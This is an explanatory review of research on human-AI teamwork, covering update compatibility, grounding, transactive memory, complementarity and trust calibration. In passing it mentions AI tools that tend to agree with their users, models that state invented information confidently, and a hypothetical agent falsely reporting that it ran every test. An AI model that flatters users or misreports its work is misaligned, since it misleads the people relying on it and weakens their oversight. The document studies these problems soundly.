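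Evidence from a less artificial setting supports the same conclusion but is only correlational. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, people played online with an AI partner and then answered questions about it. Those who won more often estimated its abilities more accurately. Knowing the partner may have helped them win, or good players may have noticed more. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error, so designers have few results to rely on besides Marvin's.

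### When an update breaks the user's model

A user's accurate model of an AI system can quickly become wrong. In a constructed example, there are 100 cases, 70 of type A and 30 of type B. The old AI gets every A case right but only 20 of the B cases. Its user has learned this, so she accepts its answers on A and does the B cases herself, with 80 per cent accuracy. Together they get 94 cases right, compared with 90 for the AI alone. This is complementarity, a joint result better than either could achieve alone.

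The developer then releases an update that gets 65 of the A cases and 28 of the B cases right. The AI has improved from 90 correct answers to 93, but the team's result depends on what the user does next. The table assumes that she would also be 80 per cent accurate on A cases.

| System | AI alone | What the user does | Team's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI | 90 | Accepts A, does B herself | 70 + 24 = 94 |
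| Updated AI | 93 | Keeps her old habits | 65 + 24 = 89 |
| Updated AI | 93 | Loses confidence and does everything herself | 56 + 24 = 80 |
| Updated AI | 93 | Accepts its answers on both types | 65 + 28 = 93 |
| A different update: 70 of 70 on A, 23 of 30 on B | 93 | Keeps her old habits | 70 + 24 = 94 |

If the user keeps her old habits, the team falls from 94 to 89, which is worse than the new AI would do alone. Experience may not correct her quickly. She will run into the new errors on A, where she relies on the AI, but she will not see the improvement on B, because she never looks at its answers there. The natural reaction is to trust the AI less, which could take the team down to 80.

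Perfect relearning does not restore the old result either. If she decides by type, the best she can do is accept everything, which gives 93, because the new AI is better than her on both types, whereas the old one was weak where she was strong. To do better, she would have to recognise the individual A cases that the new AI gets wrong.

Bansal and colleagues, in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), studied this problem as one of compatibility. The term comes from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. They call an update locally compatible if the new system is right in every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. The first update in the example fails this test on five A cases, and the alternative update in the last row passes.

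Developers rarely know what each user trusts, so the researchers also defined a compatibility score that needs only the two systems. It is the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right:

C = (cases both systems get right) ÷ (cases the old system gets right)

The score for the harmful update is between 0.92 and 0.94, depending on whether its two errors on B are new. The harmless update could score from 0.92 to 1. The ranges overlap because the score counts every new error equally, including errors on cases that the user never leaves to the AI. An update with a high score can therefore do only limited damage, but one with a somewhat lower score may do none.

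The workshop paper *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes an experiment on how updating an AI system affects the people who work with it. Players sorted 150 objects with an AI system called Marvin, which was right 80 per cent of the time until an update after the 75th object raised its accuracy to 85 per cent. For some players, the updated Marvin made errors only on objects it would have got wrong before. For example, if it had erred on blue squares, it now erred only on small blue squares. These players earned more after the update. Other players faced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right, and they earned less than players whose Marvin never improved.

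The payoffs help explain why the effect was so strong. A player who knew the error boundary perfectly would gain 0.2 cents per object from the update, or 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects. A single mistaken acceptance costs 16 cents, which is more than the whole gain. Bansal and colleagues chose this penalty to imitate high-stakes work such as medicine. An incompatible update would do less harm where mistakes are less serious.

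They also checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. Using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, they trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. The second was better every time, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a simple statistical model that predicted hospital deaths, where the new version misclassified 60 per cent of the cases that the old one had got right.

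Their remedy changes what the training process penalises. Training normally minimises a loss, L, which measures how wrong the predictions are. They added a second term:

L_c = L + λ × D

Here D is the same kind of loss, counted only on the examples the old model got right, and λ sets its weight. Raising λ penalizes new errors more than old ones. At first, compatibility rose with little loss of accuracy, and only high levels of compatibility reduced accuracy substantially. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users and obtained better trade-offs on average, though the gains varied widely between users.

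A developer can also keep the update unchanged and tell the user about it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes showing people how an AI system performs on particular groups of cases. In the example above, a note giving the new results for A and B would let the user reach 93 immediately, without a period of worse results while she finds out for herself.

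### AI systems that model the person

Bansal's players learned about Marvin, which learned nothing about them. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to infer what someone else believes, wants and intends. When a person and an AI system each make such inferences about the other, researchers call this mutual theory of mind.

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a cooking game where a person and an agent made burgers together in a narrow kitchen. The agent combined fixed rules with GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. At regular intervals, an extra module read the game history and wrote a short description of the person's habits, such as a preference for the most urgent orders. The agent used this description to adjust its plans. In the comparison condition, the researchers switched the module off.

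The researchers recruited 80 participants and kept valid data from 68. Each person played three games with each version of the agent, without being told how the versions differed. The researchers also split participants into four groups according to who could send messages. The table gives the average of the participants' best scores.

| Who could send messages | People | Agent without the module | Agent with the module |
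|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 163.75 | 165.00 |
| Only the person | 17 | 175.59 | 168.53 |
| Only the agent | 17 | 168.53 | 169.71 |
| Neither | 18 | 177.22 | 180.83 |

The module made no significant difference to the score. The largest gap between the two versions was about 7 points, less than half the value of the lowest-scoring burger. But people felt that the agent with the module understood them better, an effect of 0.34 standard deviations. The effect on how well they felt they understood the agent was about half that size.

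The module may not have been very good. Before the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues paired the agent with a rule-based partner for ten games in each condition, and it averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without. They describe this as a significant improvement, but scores varied so much from game to game that a gap this large could arise by chance about one time in eight. Or people may have adapted to either version of the agent, leaving the module little to add. Participants said they watched what the agent did and adjusted to it, and most sent less than one message per game.

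*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) reported a similar result. In its experiment, an agent inferred its human teammate's goals and shared its inference automatically, on request or not at all. Sharing did not significantly improve performance or overall satisfaction, and it did not add to people's mental workload. But participants' comments suggested that it helped them adapt their strategies and made the work feel more collaborative.

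In these experiments, an AI system had something like a model of its teammate, which answers an objection that Andrews and colleagues raised in 2022. But feeling understood does not show that the agent's description was right. A researcher could check by asking participants what they had been trying to do and comparing their answers with what the module wrote. The lack of benefit is also specific to the task. In an open kitchen, a person can see what the agent is doing, so inference helps less than it would in work where most of what matters is out of sight.

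### Grounding

People who talk to each other do not have to infer everything, because they can ask. Common ground is what the parties to a conversation know and know that they share. Grounding is the work of establishing it by checking and repairing as the conversation goes on. (In AI research the word also has other meanings, such as connecting a model's words to things in the world.)

Suppose a dispatcher tells a driver to meet the crew at the north entrance. The driver asks whether she means the one by the car park, she says yes, and he says he is on his way. She has presented some information, he has checked it, and both can now take the meeting place for granted. Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, whose 1991 account most later work follows, argued that people aim to understand each other well enough for their current purposes and try to keep their joint effort low. It often takes less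 effort to say something rough and fix it than to compose a perfect message. In experiments since the 1960s, pairs of people who repeatedly described odd shapes to each other settled on short names for them and came to need fewer words and corrections.

Grounding is one way separate mental models become shared. According to Andrews and colleagues, a 2011 study by Van den Bossche and colleagues found that shared models developed more in teams whose members argued out their differences, while building on one another's ideas had no significant link to shared models. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) warns that people readily take silence for agreement, and that apparent acceptance may hide a misunderstanding. It discusses pairs of people who work from slightly different maps. If one map shows a single bridge and the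 other shows two, both people can agree to meet at "the bridge" without realizing that they may mean different bridges.

### Do language models ask, confirm and repair?

Early chatbot models did little grounding. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and requests for charity donations. For every message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they had GPT-3.5 write a replacement based on the conversation up to that point. They then used GPT-4 to label three kinds of grounding act in both versions: questions that clear up a possible misunderstanding, follow-up questions, and plain acknowledgements such as "I see".

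GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5 per cent less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 28 per cent of messages and GPT-3.5 in 11 per cent. People asked for clarification in 3 per cent of messages, and GPT-3.5 never did. GPT-4 was little better, asking follow-up questions in 12 per cent of messages and asking for clarification in fewer than 1 per cent. When the models did ask, they seldom did so at the points where a person had asked.

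Shaikh and colleagues traced part of the gap to preference training, in which developers adjust a model to favour answers that people rate highly. Raters usually compare alternative replies to a single message and do not see how the conversation would continue, so a complete answer may look better than a question. After preference training, the open model Mistral asked fewer follow-up questions but gave more acknowledgements, and all three kinds of act matched the human pattern less closely. When prompted to do more grounding, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42 per cent of messages, far more than people did, but still asked for clarification in only about 1 per cent.

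The study tested single messages in other people's conversations. Nobody answered the model's questions or suffered from its mistakes, so it shows a difference in behaviour but not what problems that difference causes. The models are also long out of date.

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) presents a test that comes closer to teamwork. A person and an AI system solve a puzzle together through conversation and action, and the researchers vary how much of the task's state the partners can see. The pair can succeed only if they refer to the same things and repair their mistakes. This matters because a language model can easily say it has understood and then act in a way that doesn't fit what the person meant. When people worked with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, the results reproduced established findings about human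 pairs but also clearly differed from them.

Poelitz and colleagues also review recent work, which shows some progress. Two 2026 studies, by Jones and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues, found that people and AI systems settle on shared names for objects as they talk, much as human pairs do. Poelitz and colleagues caution that a model might do this merely by repeating words already in the conversation. Some products now ask clarifying questions before they start a long piece of research. A 2025 study by Shaikh and colleagues still found that models asked for clarification less often than people did, but Wu and colleagues found the same year that adapting models to do more grounding improved collaboration. GPT-4.1 is several generations behind the leading models of late 2026, so its results may not apply to them.

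In a 2016 study that Poelitz and colleagues cite, Corti and Gillespie found that people made less effort to repair a misunderstanding when they believed they were talking to an AI system. Good questions from the system would reduce the need for such repairs, but the system cannot correct a misunderstanding that neither it nor the user has detected.

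## How do teams use what each member knows best?

A team benefits from members who know different things only if it uses the relevant knowledge when making a decision. Groups of people often fail to do this because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows. People and AI systems also know different things, but in experiments from 2020 to 2023, the two together did worse, on average, than the better of them alone. One possible reason is that most of these experiments gave people no way to find out what the system was good at.

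### Who knows what

The psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues introduced transactive memory in 1985 to explain how couples remember things. One partner keeps track of birthdays and the other of car repairs, and each can ask the other for what they know. In *Transactive Memory Systems*, Lewis and Herndon (2011) divide such a system into a structure and a set of processes. The structure is what each partner alone knows, plus what both know about who knows what. The processes are encoding, storage and retrieval. When a mechanic calls, whoever answers passes the message to the partner who looks after the car (encoding), who remembers it (storage) and can supply it when the other asks (retrieval).

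A team's division of knowledge changes as members use it. With each successful request, both partners learn a little more about who knows what, and someone who can rely on a partner for one subject has more time to learn another. Partners sometimes also combine what they know into something neither knew before.

Lewis and Herndon describe a 1995 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which groups assembled electronic equipment. Groups whose members had trained together remembered the task and performed it better than those whose members had trained separately, and the researchers attributed this to transactive memory. Outside the laboratory, researchers usually rely on the questionnaire about specialisation, credibility and coordination. In *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*, Lewis (2003) tested the questionnaire's 15 items on 124 laboratory teams, 64 consulting teams of business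 students and 27 teams from technology companies. Lewis and Herndon warn that the three qualities are only signs of transactive memory, so a high score on one of them means little by itself. For example, a team may coordinate smoothly just because its work is simple.

Members can also be wrong about who knows what. Hollingshead and Fraidin found in 2003 that people used gender stereotypes to guess what a partner knew. In a 2007 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, groups that had replaced one member tended to keep their old division of knowledge, and their work suffered. When the researchers coached such groups to reflect on what their members knew, the groups did better than those whose membership had stayed the same.

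### Why groups miss what one member knows

In a hidden profile, the best option looks worse to every member of a group until they pool what they know. Stasser and Titus began research on this problem in 1985.

Suppose a committee of three is choosing between two sites for an ambulance station. The north site has four advantages, which all three members know. The south site has six, but each member knows only two, and each knows a different two. All the advantages count equally.

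| Who is judging | Known advantages of north | Known advantages of south | Better site on this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one member | 4 | 2 | North |
| All three, if they pool everything | 4 | 6 | South |

Discussion is unlikely to solve the problem, because a fact that all three members know is more likely to come up than one that only a single member knows. Suppose each member has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any fact she knows. An advantage of the north site, which all three know, then has a 78 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.6³), while an advantage of the south site, which only one knows, has a 40 per cent chance. On average, the discussion will cover 3.1 of the north site's four advantages and 2.4 of the south's six. Each member will leave knowing all four advantages of the north site but an average of only 3.6 for the south (her own two and 1.6 of the other four).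 The average would favour the south only if members mentioned more than half of what they know.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, pooled 72 studies of 4,795 groups and found a strong bias toward discussing facts that more members already knew. The corrected correlation between how many members knew a fact and how much the group discussed it was .69. A correlation near zero would mean that groups spent equal time on shared and unshared facts.

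Groups that shared more information performed better, with a corrected correlation of .42. The correlation was .50 for sharing facts that only one member had and .32 for talking openly in general. This difference may partly reflect how the studies were done. To study unshared facts, researchers tended to give the facts to members of laboratory groups, while studies of openness relied more on members' own reports. The link was much weaker for objective results, such as profits or a simulation score (.21, from eight studies), than for ratings of performance (.51, from four).

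Teams tended to share information least when sharing it would have helped them most. They shared more when members were alike (.22) and when more members could have found the right answer alone (.52). Structured discussion, such as researchers telling members to go through all their information before deciding, also went with more sharing (.41). But sharing may not be enough, because people tend to give more weight to facts that support their first choice. One set of experiments suggests that almost half of groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even after exchanging all the relevant information.

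### Does a division of knowledge suit human-AI teams?

Transactive memory seems to fit human-AI teams better than identical knowledge does. A person is usually paired with an AI system because they are good at different things, and transactive memory requires the team to share only an understanding of which member is good at what. The ambulance dispatcher, for example, needs to know that her route planner handles traffic well but has no information about the street market that closes a road on Saturdays.

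It is harder to judge accurately what an AI system knows than what a colleague knows. People can infer a lot about a colleague's knowledge from a job title such as "cardiologist", and more from a reputation. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems lack reputations and role expectations, and that users may take fluent writing as evidence of correctness. An AI system's abilities also need not follow the boundaries between human professions, so a system that drafts a good contract may still miscount its clauses.

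A route planner that has no information about the dispatcher has no basis for directing questions about the market to her. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems keep track of members' expertise, point out gaps and bring up relevant past decisions. They also warn that language models can present invented or outdated information confidently, and that people have practical know-how that AI systems lack. Their paper offers a framework and does not test whether such a system would improve a team's decisions.

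An AI system could list all ten advantages in seconds if all three members of the ambulance committee gave it their notes. The list would remove the bias in what gets mentioned, but it would leave out any fact that a member never wrote down.

Researchers would also need to change how they measure transactive memory. Members of a human team usually become more specialised as they divide up the learning, so specialisation is a sign that the system is working. A person and an AI system know different things from the start, so they would score high on specialisation even without any transactive memory. *Transactive memory in organizational groups* (2003) is a better starting point because it studied long-standing groups and also measured whether members agreed about who knew what and whether they were right. A researcher could ask a person to predict which questions an AI system will answer correctly,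 ask the system to do the same for the person, and repeat the test after each update to the system.

### When the pair beats both of its members

Complementarity is the benefit that a division of knowledge should produce. Chen and colleagues define it with a condition that, in simplified form, is:

R(person and AI) > max[R(person alone), R(AI alone)]

R is the quality of the result, and "max" means the larger of the two values in brackets. A weaker standard, augmentation, requires only that the pair beat the person alone. Augmentation may be enough for a hospital that cannot legally leave a diagnosis to software. If the AI system could do the whole job, augmentation is not a good reason to involve a person.

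*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested both standards on 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The effects are in Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
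|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … when the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| … when the task was to decide | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … when the task was to create something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, AI systems helped people, but the pair did worse than the better member alone. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines insight, which people can supply, with routine filling-in, which AI systems do well. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the system each made the whole decision, and the person then chose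 between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned the person and the system separate parts of the task in advance, and their gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative skill with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks. The AI system was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying photographs of birds. People were worse than the system at spotting fake reviews but better at classifying birds.

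The outcome depends on the cases that only one of the two gets right. If *b* is the share of cases both get right, *d* is the share only one gets right, and *s* is the share of the latter cases that the pair answers correctly, then the pair's accuracy is *b* + *s* × *d*. The last three rows of the table use this formula and assume that the person's and the system's errors are independent, and that the pair always fails when both are wrong.

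| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Together | 69% | 90% |
| Cases that only one gets right (*d*) | 48% | 36% |
| Value of *s* needed to match the better of the two | 69% | 61% |
| Value of *s* achieved | 60% | 86% |

With the reviews, when only the person or only the AI system was right, always following the AI system would have given the right answer 69 per cent of the time. People were right in about 60 per cent of these cases. With the birds, they did much better than they would have by always trusting themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

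The findings depend on how researchers set up the experiments. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision, so the results provide little evidence about teams in which the AI system decides or each member decides some cases. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out tasks that a person or an AI system could not do alone, where the benefit of combining them may be largest. The experiments predate today's language-model agents. AI systems have since overtaken people on many more tasks, and if the pattern still holds, more work is now of the kind on which the pairs lost most.

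### Did people have a chance to learn?

People need a chance to discover how knowledge is divided in a team before they can make much use of it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis and recorded what participants could have learned. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases without practice. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants found out the correct answers as they worked.

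Without this feedback, pairs did somewhat worse than the better member (−0.17, plausible range −0.37 to 0.00). With feedback, they did slightly better (+0.12, range −0.28 to 0.34). The estimated difference was 0.34, and its range just included zero.

The contrast was stronger in experiments where the AI system explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss (−0.31), and explanations with feedback with a possible gain (+0.30, from −0.18 to 0.48). The evidence for an effect of feedback was about 21 to 1 in these experiments, compared with 2.4 to 1 across all the experiments. An explanation may sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, and feedback gives people a way to check.

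This is a good reason to doubt that Vaccaro's average applies to people who have worked with a system for months. It does not show that such people achieve complementarity, because even the most favourable estimate is compatible with no gain. None of the papers varied feedback alone, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, although the direction of the result held when Berger and colleagues controlled for other features one at a time. They posted the paper in December 2025 as *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*. The published version has a more cautious title and adds that the results are correlational.

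The evidence on feedback with explanations is also thin. It consists of 24 results, and the preprint lists only five publications that combined the two. One image-classification study is listed with 48 results, about half of the 98 with feedback, although the list's counts add up to more than 98.

What people learn matters too. Someone who learns that an AI system is better overall, and so always accepts its answer, will match the system but never beat it, which would remove the loss without producing complementarity. To beat it, they have to learn which cases the system gets wrong, as the best players did in Bansal's box-sorting game. In three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow learning case by case, participants moved towards the better-performing AI system when there was useful information to learn from. This is the more limited kind of learning, about which system is better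 overall. Even that would be difficult in many jobs, because the correct answer arrives months later or never.

### A field experiment at Procter & Gamble

Most of this evidence comes from studies in which one person judges cases with advice from an AI system. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment closer to ordinary teamwork, which researchers ran between May and July 2024 at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. They randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side. In a one-day online workshop, participants developed proposals for real problems in their business units, and experts rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

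| Who wrote the proposal | Average quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Share in the top tenth of all proposals |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with the AI tool did at least as well as two people without it. Pairs with the tool scored about 0.15 higher on average quality than pairs without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pairs with the tool also produced more top-rated proposals than any other group. Their lead over individuals without it was statistically significant, but their lead over pairs without it could be due to chance.

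The tool also changed what specialists proposed. Without AI, R&D staff working alone tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff market-oriented ones, but this difference largely disappeared with AI. Pairs without AI also tended to produce proposals that were either mostly technical or mostly commercial, perhaps because one member dominated. Proposals from pairs with AI were spread more evenly across the range from technical to commercial.

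The experiment had no condition in which the AI tool worked alone, so it shows augmentation but cannot show complementarity. This gap matters because many participants kept more than three-quarters of the tool's sentences in their final proposals, and the tool alone might have scored almost as well. Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, though length was unrelated to ratings among people who worked without AI. Gifts from Procter & Gamble to Harvard Business School supported the school's AI institute, and one of the researchers, Karim Lakhani, had earlier been a paid consultant to the company.

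### An AI system that knows a little of everything

An R&D specialist who needs commercial advice normally has to know whom to ask. With the AI tool, she could write a reasonable commercial plan without knowing anyone in the commercial department. For general knowledge like this, the tool seems to remove the need for transactive memory (knowing who knows what), because one source covers every subject.

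*The Cybernetic Teammate* offers a rough estimate of how much the tool replaced a colleague. The tool improved individuals' proposals by 0.37 and pairs' by about 0.15, so perhaps 60 per cent of the individuals' gain came from the tool doing what a human partner would have done. However, the gain for pairs is too uncertain for a precise estimate.

The tool could not supply what only a colleague knew, such as a retailer's complaint from last week or a fault on one factory's packaging line. In a hidden profile, facts like these decide the answer. The researchers did not track such facts, so the experiment does not show whether people who used AI asked for them less often.

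Colleagues may also be more useful for judging ideas than for supplying them. Participants wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 per cent for individuals and pairs with AI. Those with AI still chose better ideas, because their ideas were better on average. The researchers suggest that AI tools tend to agree with their users, and that people may find it harder to evaluate ideas they did not fully work out themselves. An R&D specialist with a plausible commercial plan therefore still needs to know which colleague could tell her if it is wrong.

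In transactive memory, people deepen their own expertise because they can leave other subjects to colleagues. They might also specialise more if they can leave those subjects to an AI system. But if everyone takes the same general knowledge from the same system, members could become more alike and contribute fewer facts that their colleagues don't already know. A one-day workshop is too short to show what happens to specialisation over several years.

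### Useful work that never reaches the answer

Even when members contribute the right knowledge, the team's final answer can leave it out. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) studied this in 1,482 simulated sessions. The language model DeepSeek V3.2 played both the AI agent and its "human" colleagues, who had instructions to behave like a data analyst or a researcher. The teams answered questions about archaeological data in a workspace where members could send messages, run code and edit the answer.

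The agent alone scored 0.71 out of 1. With one simulated colleague it scored 0.69 or 0.68, and with two it scored 0.63. The team with two simulated colleagues covered about as many of the steps in a sound analysis as the agent alone (62 per cent against 63), but its final answers had less support from the evidence it had gathered (0.19 against 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1).

In one session, the question was when copper first peaked. The simulated analyst asked for broader evidence and a check that the answer fitted the question. The agent went ahead with a method that smoothed the data and reported the 9th century BCE. The correct answer was the 35th century BCE. The analyst's concern was relevant, but nothing required the agent to address it before answering.

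Kotalwar and colleagues then had teams build a transactive memory deliberately. Before starting, members wrote down who knew what, whom to trust on each subject and what evidence the answer needed. They also decided which actions needed a particular member's approval. With both the record and the approvals, the three-member team's score rose from 0.63 to 0.76. The record alone raised it to 0.69, and approvals alone, with approvers chosen by the researchers, raised it to 0.64. Recording who the expert is may help more when that expert can also stop a mistake.

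These differences are uncertain because the scores have standard errors of 0.05 to 0.07. The best team's lead over the agent alone (0.76 against 0.71) could easily be chance. The simulated colleagues ran on the same model as the agent, and their instructions told them what to pay attention to but gave them no facts that the agent lacked. The simulation therefore tests how a team handles contributions, not how it pools different knowledge. Real colleagues would bring such facts, so a real team could gain more. They might also lose patience with the procedure, which tripled the number of messages per session from about 6 to 18.

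## Is trust between teammates a good model for trust in AI?

People act on a colleague's knowledge only if they trust it, so a team can know exactly who is good at what and still ignore the right member. Research on trust between people describes fairly well what users look for in an AI system, but it is a worse guide to what designers should aim for. Studies of human teams mostly measure how much members trust one another, whereas users of an AI system do best by trusting it when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. The usual design remedies change how much people rely on AI systems more than they improve people's judgment about when to rely on them.

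### Why people trust a colleague

The definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). They argued that this willingness depends partly on the person who trusts, since some people trust strangers more readily than others do. It also depends on how that person sees a colleague's ability, benevolence and integrity.

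Ability means skill in a particular area, so a manager may trust an analyst with a forecast but not with an important customer. Benevolence means wanting to do good for the person placing the trust, apart from any reward. Integrity means keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable.

Mayer and colleagues give the example of a junior employee who wonders whether to tell a mentor about her mistakes. An able mentor knows whom in the company to speak to, and one with integrity does what he says. But a mentor with both qualities may still use what she tells him to benefit the company at her expense if he has no particular attachment to her. A kind mentor who lacks ability might also damage her career by telling the wrong person.

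They also distinguished trust from predictability. A manager who punishes everyone who brings bad news is predictable, which is why nobody risks telling him anything.

### Which grounds carry over to an AI system

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, applied this research to machines such as autopilots and plant controllers. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They described the basis of this attitude using three categories that Lee and Moray proposed in 1992, and matched them to Mayer's.

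| Ground for trusting a colleague | Counterpart for a machine | What it covers | Example: an ambulance route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | What the machine does and how reliably | How often its route turns out to be the fastest |
| Integrity | Process | How it works, and whether that suits the situation | Whether it uses live traffic data |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Why its designers built it, and whether this use fits their intent | Whether they built it for ambulances or for parcel vans |

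Ability carries over to AI with the least change. Researchers can count how often an AI system is right, both overall and for each kind of case. Ability also seems to matter most to users. Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) reports two experiments with a simulated industrial process, in which operators' trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent they thought it was.

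Integrity carries over only partly to AI. A planner that uses live traffic data has a suitable method, but it isn't keeping its word to anyone. A language-model agent comes closer to the original idea because it makes statements about its own work, and integrity in Mayer's model includes agreement between words and actions. If an agent reports that it has run every test, people can check the log. They can find that its reports are unreliable without deciding whether it has principles.

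Benevolence is the hardest of the three to apply to AI. In *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015) argue that people can have confidence in a machine but cannot trust it unless the machine itself understands trust. They say that when a machine fails, people consider the manufacturer untrustworthy, because the machine has no free will. Mayer's definition partly supports them, since it covers only a party that the trusting person perceives as acting "with volition".

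Mayer's model concerns what the trusting person perceives, so it correctly describes someone who confides in an AI system because she believes it cares about her, even if that belief is false. People also seem to have the same concept of trust for people and machines. According to Abbass and colleagues, Jian and colleagues found this pattern when they had people rate words connected with trust. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe a study in which signs of an agent's ability and benevolence predicted whether people complied with its requests, while signs of integrity were less informative.

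Benevolence is therefore useful for describing what users believe, but it can mislead as a description of the system, because a designer can give a system a warm tone without changing whose interests it serves. Lee and See's category of purpose focuses on the designers instead. Suppose the vendor of the ambulance planner also owns a private hospital, and the planner slightly favours it. The dispatcher could be right about the planner's accuracy and method and still be wrong to let it choose where patients go. Like the junior employee judging her mentor, the dispatcher has to ask whether the vendor is on their side.

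Trust between teammates is also an incomplete model for trust in AI because it runs in both directions. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to a supposed second operator, depending on the condition. The same software ran the pump in both conditions. People were more likely to hand over to the supposed operator if they thought that others saw them as untrustworthy. With the automatic controller, this made no difference, and the decision depended more strongly on how much they trusted it. One explanation is that people felt they shared responsibility with another operator but carried it alone with a machine.

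### More trust, or trust that fits

Researchers who study human teams and those who study automation differ most in what they count as success. Team researchers usually average the members' trust in one another and check whether teams with more trust perform better. Those teams do perform modestly better. Automation researchers treat excess trust as a fault. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also mention paper mills where operators trusted automation too little and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

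Some of this difference makes sense, because people respond to being trusted. A colleague may act reliably to earn a favourable response, or hold back if she feels distrusted, so more trust can make her better at the job. But an AI system that is right 80 per cent of the time generally stays that accurate however much its user trusts it.

Misplaced trust is harmful between people too, as Lee and See acknowledge. For example, a surgeon gains nothing from trusting an incompetent anaesthetist. Studies that correlate average trust with performance cannot show how well placed the trust was. This limitation may matter little in many workplaces, because employers select and train people until most deserve a fair amount of trust.

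Lee and See use three terms to describe how well a person's trust matches a machine's capability. Calibration is the match between the level of trust and what the machine can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes. Specificity is whether a person trusts particular functions at particular times or the system as a whole. A dispatcher who always has the same moderate trust in her planning software may be right on average, but if the software fails mainly at night, she will trust it too little during the day and too much at night.

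### The same amount of reliance with different results

A constructed example shows how much this can matter. An AI system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its user is right in 70 per cent of the cases she decides alone. Her total is:

correct answers = (right answers among those she accepts) + 0.7 × (cases she decides alone)

| What the user does | AI answers accepted | Of those, right | Right among the cases she decides alone | Total correct |
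|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts 75 chosen at random | 75 | 60 | 17.5 | 77.5 |
| Accepts 75 and mostly avoids the errors | 75 | 70 | 17.5 | 87.5 |
| Accepts 75, including every error | 75 | 55 | 17.5 | 72.5 |
| Accepts only the answers that are right | 80 | 80 | 14 | 94 |

Three of these users accept exactly 75 answers, yet their totals range from 72.5 to 87.5. If a researcher asked them how much they trusted the system, all three might give the same rating. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticizes much of the field for often measuring trust with one overall rating, even though calibration is a relation between trust and capability.

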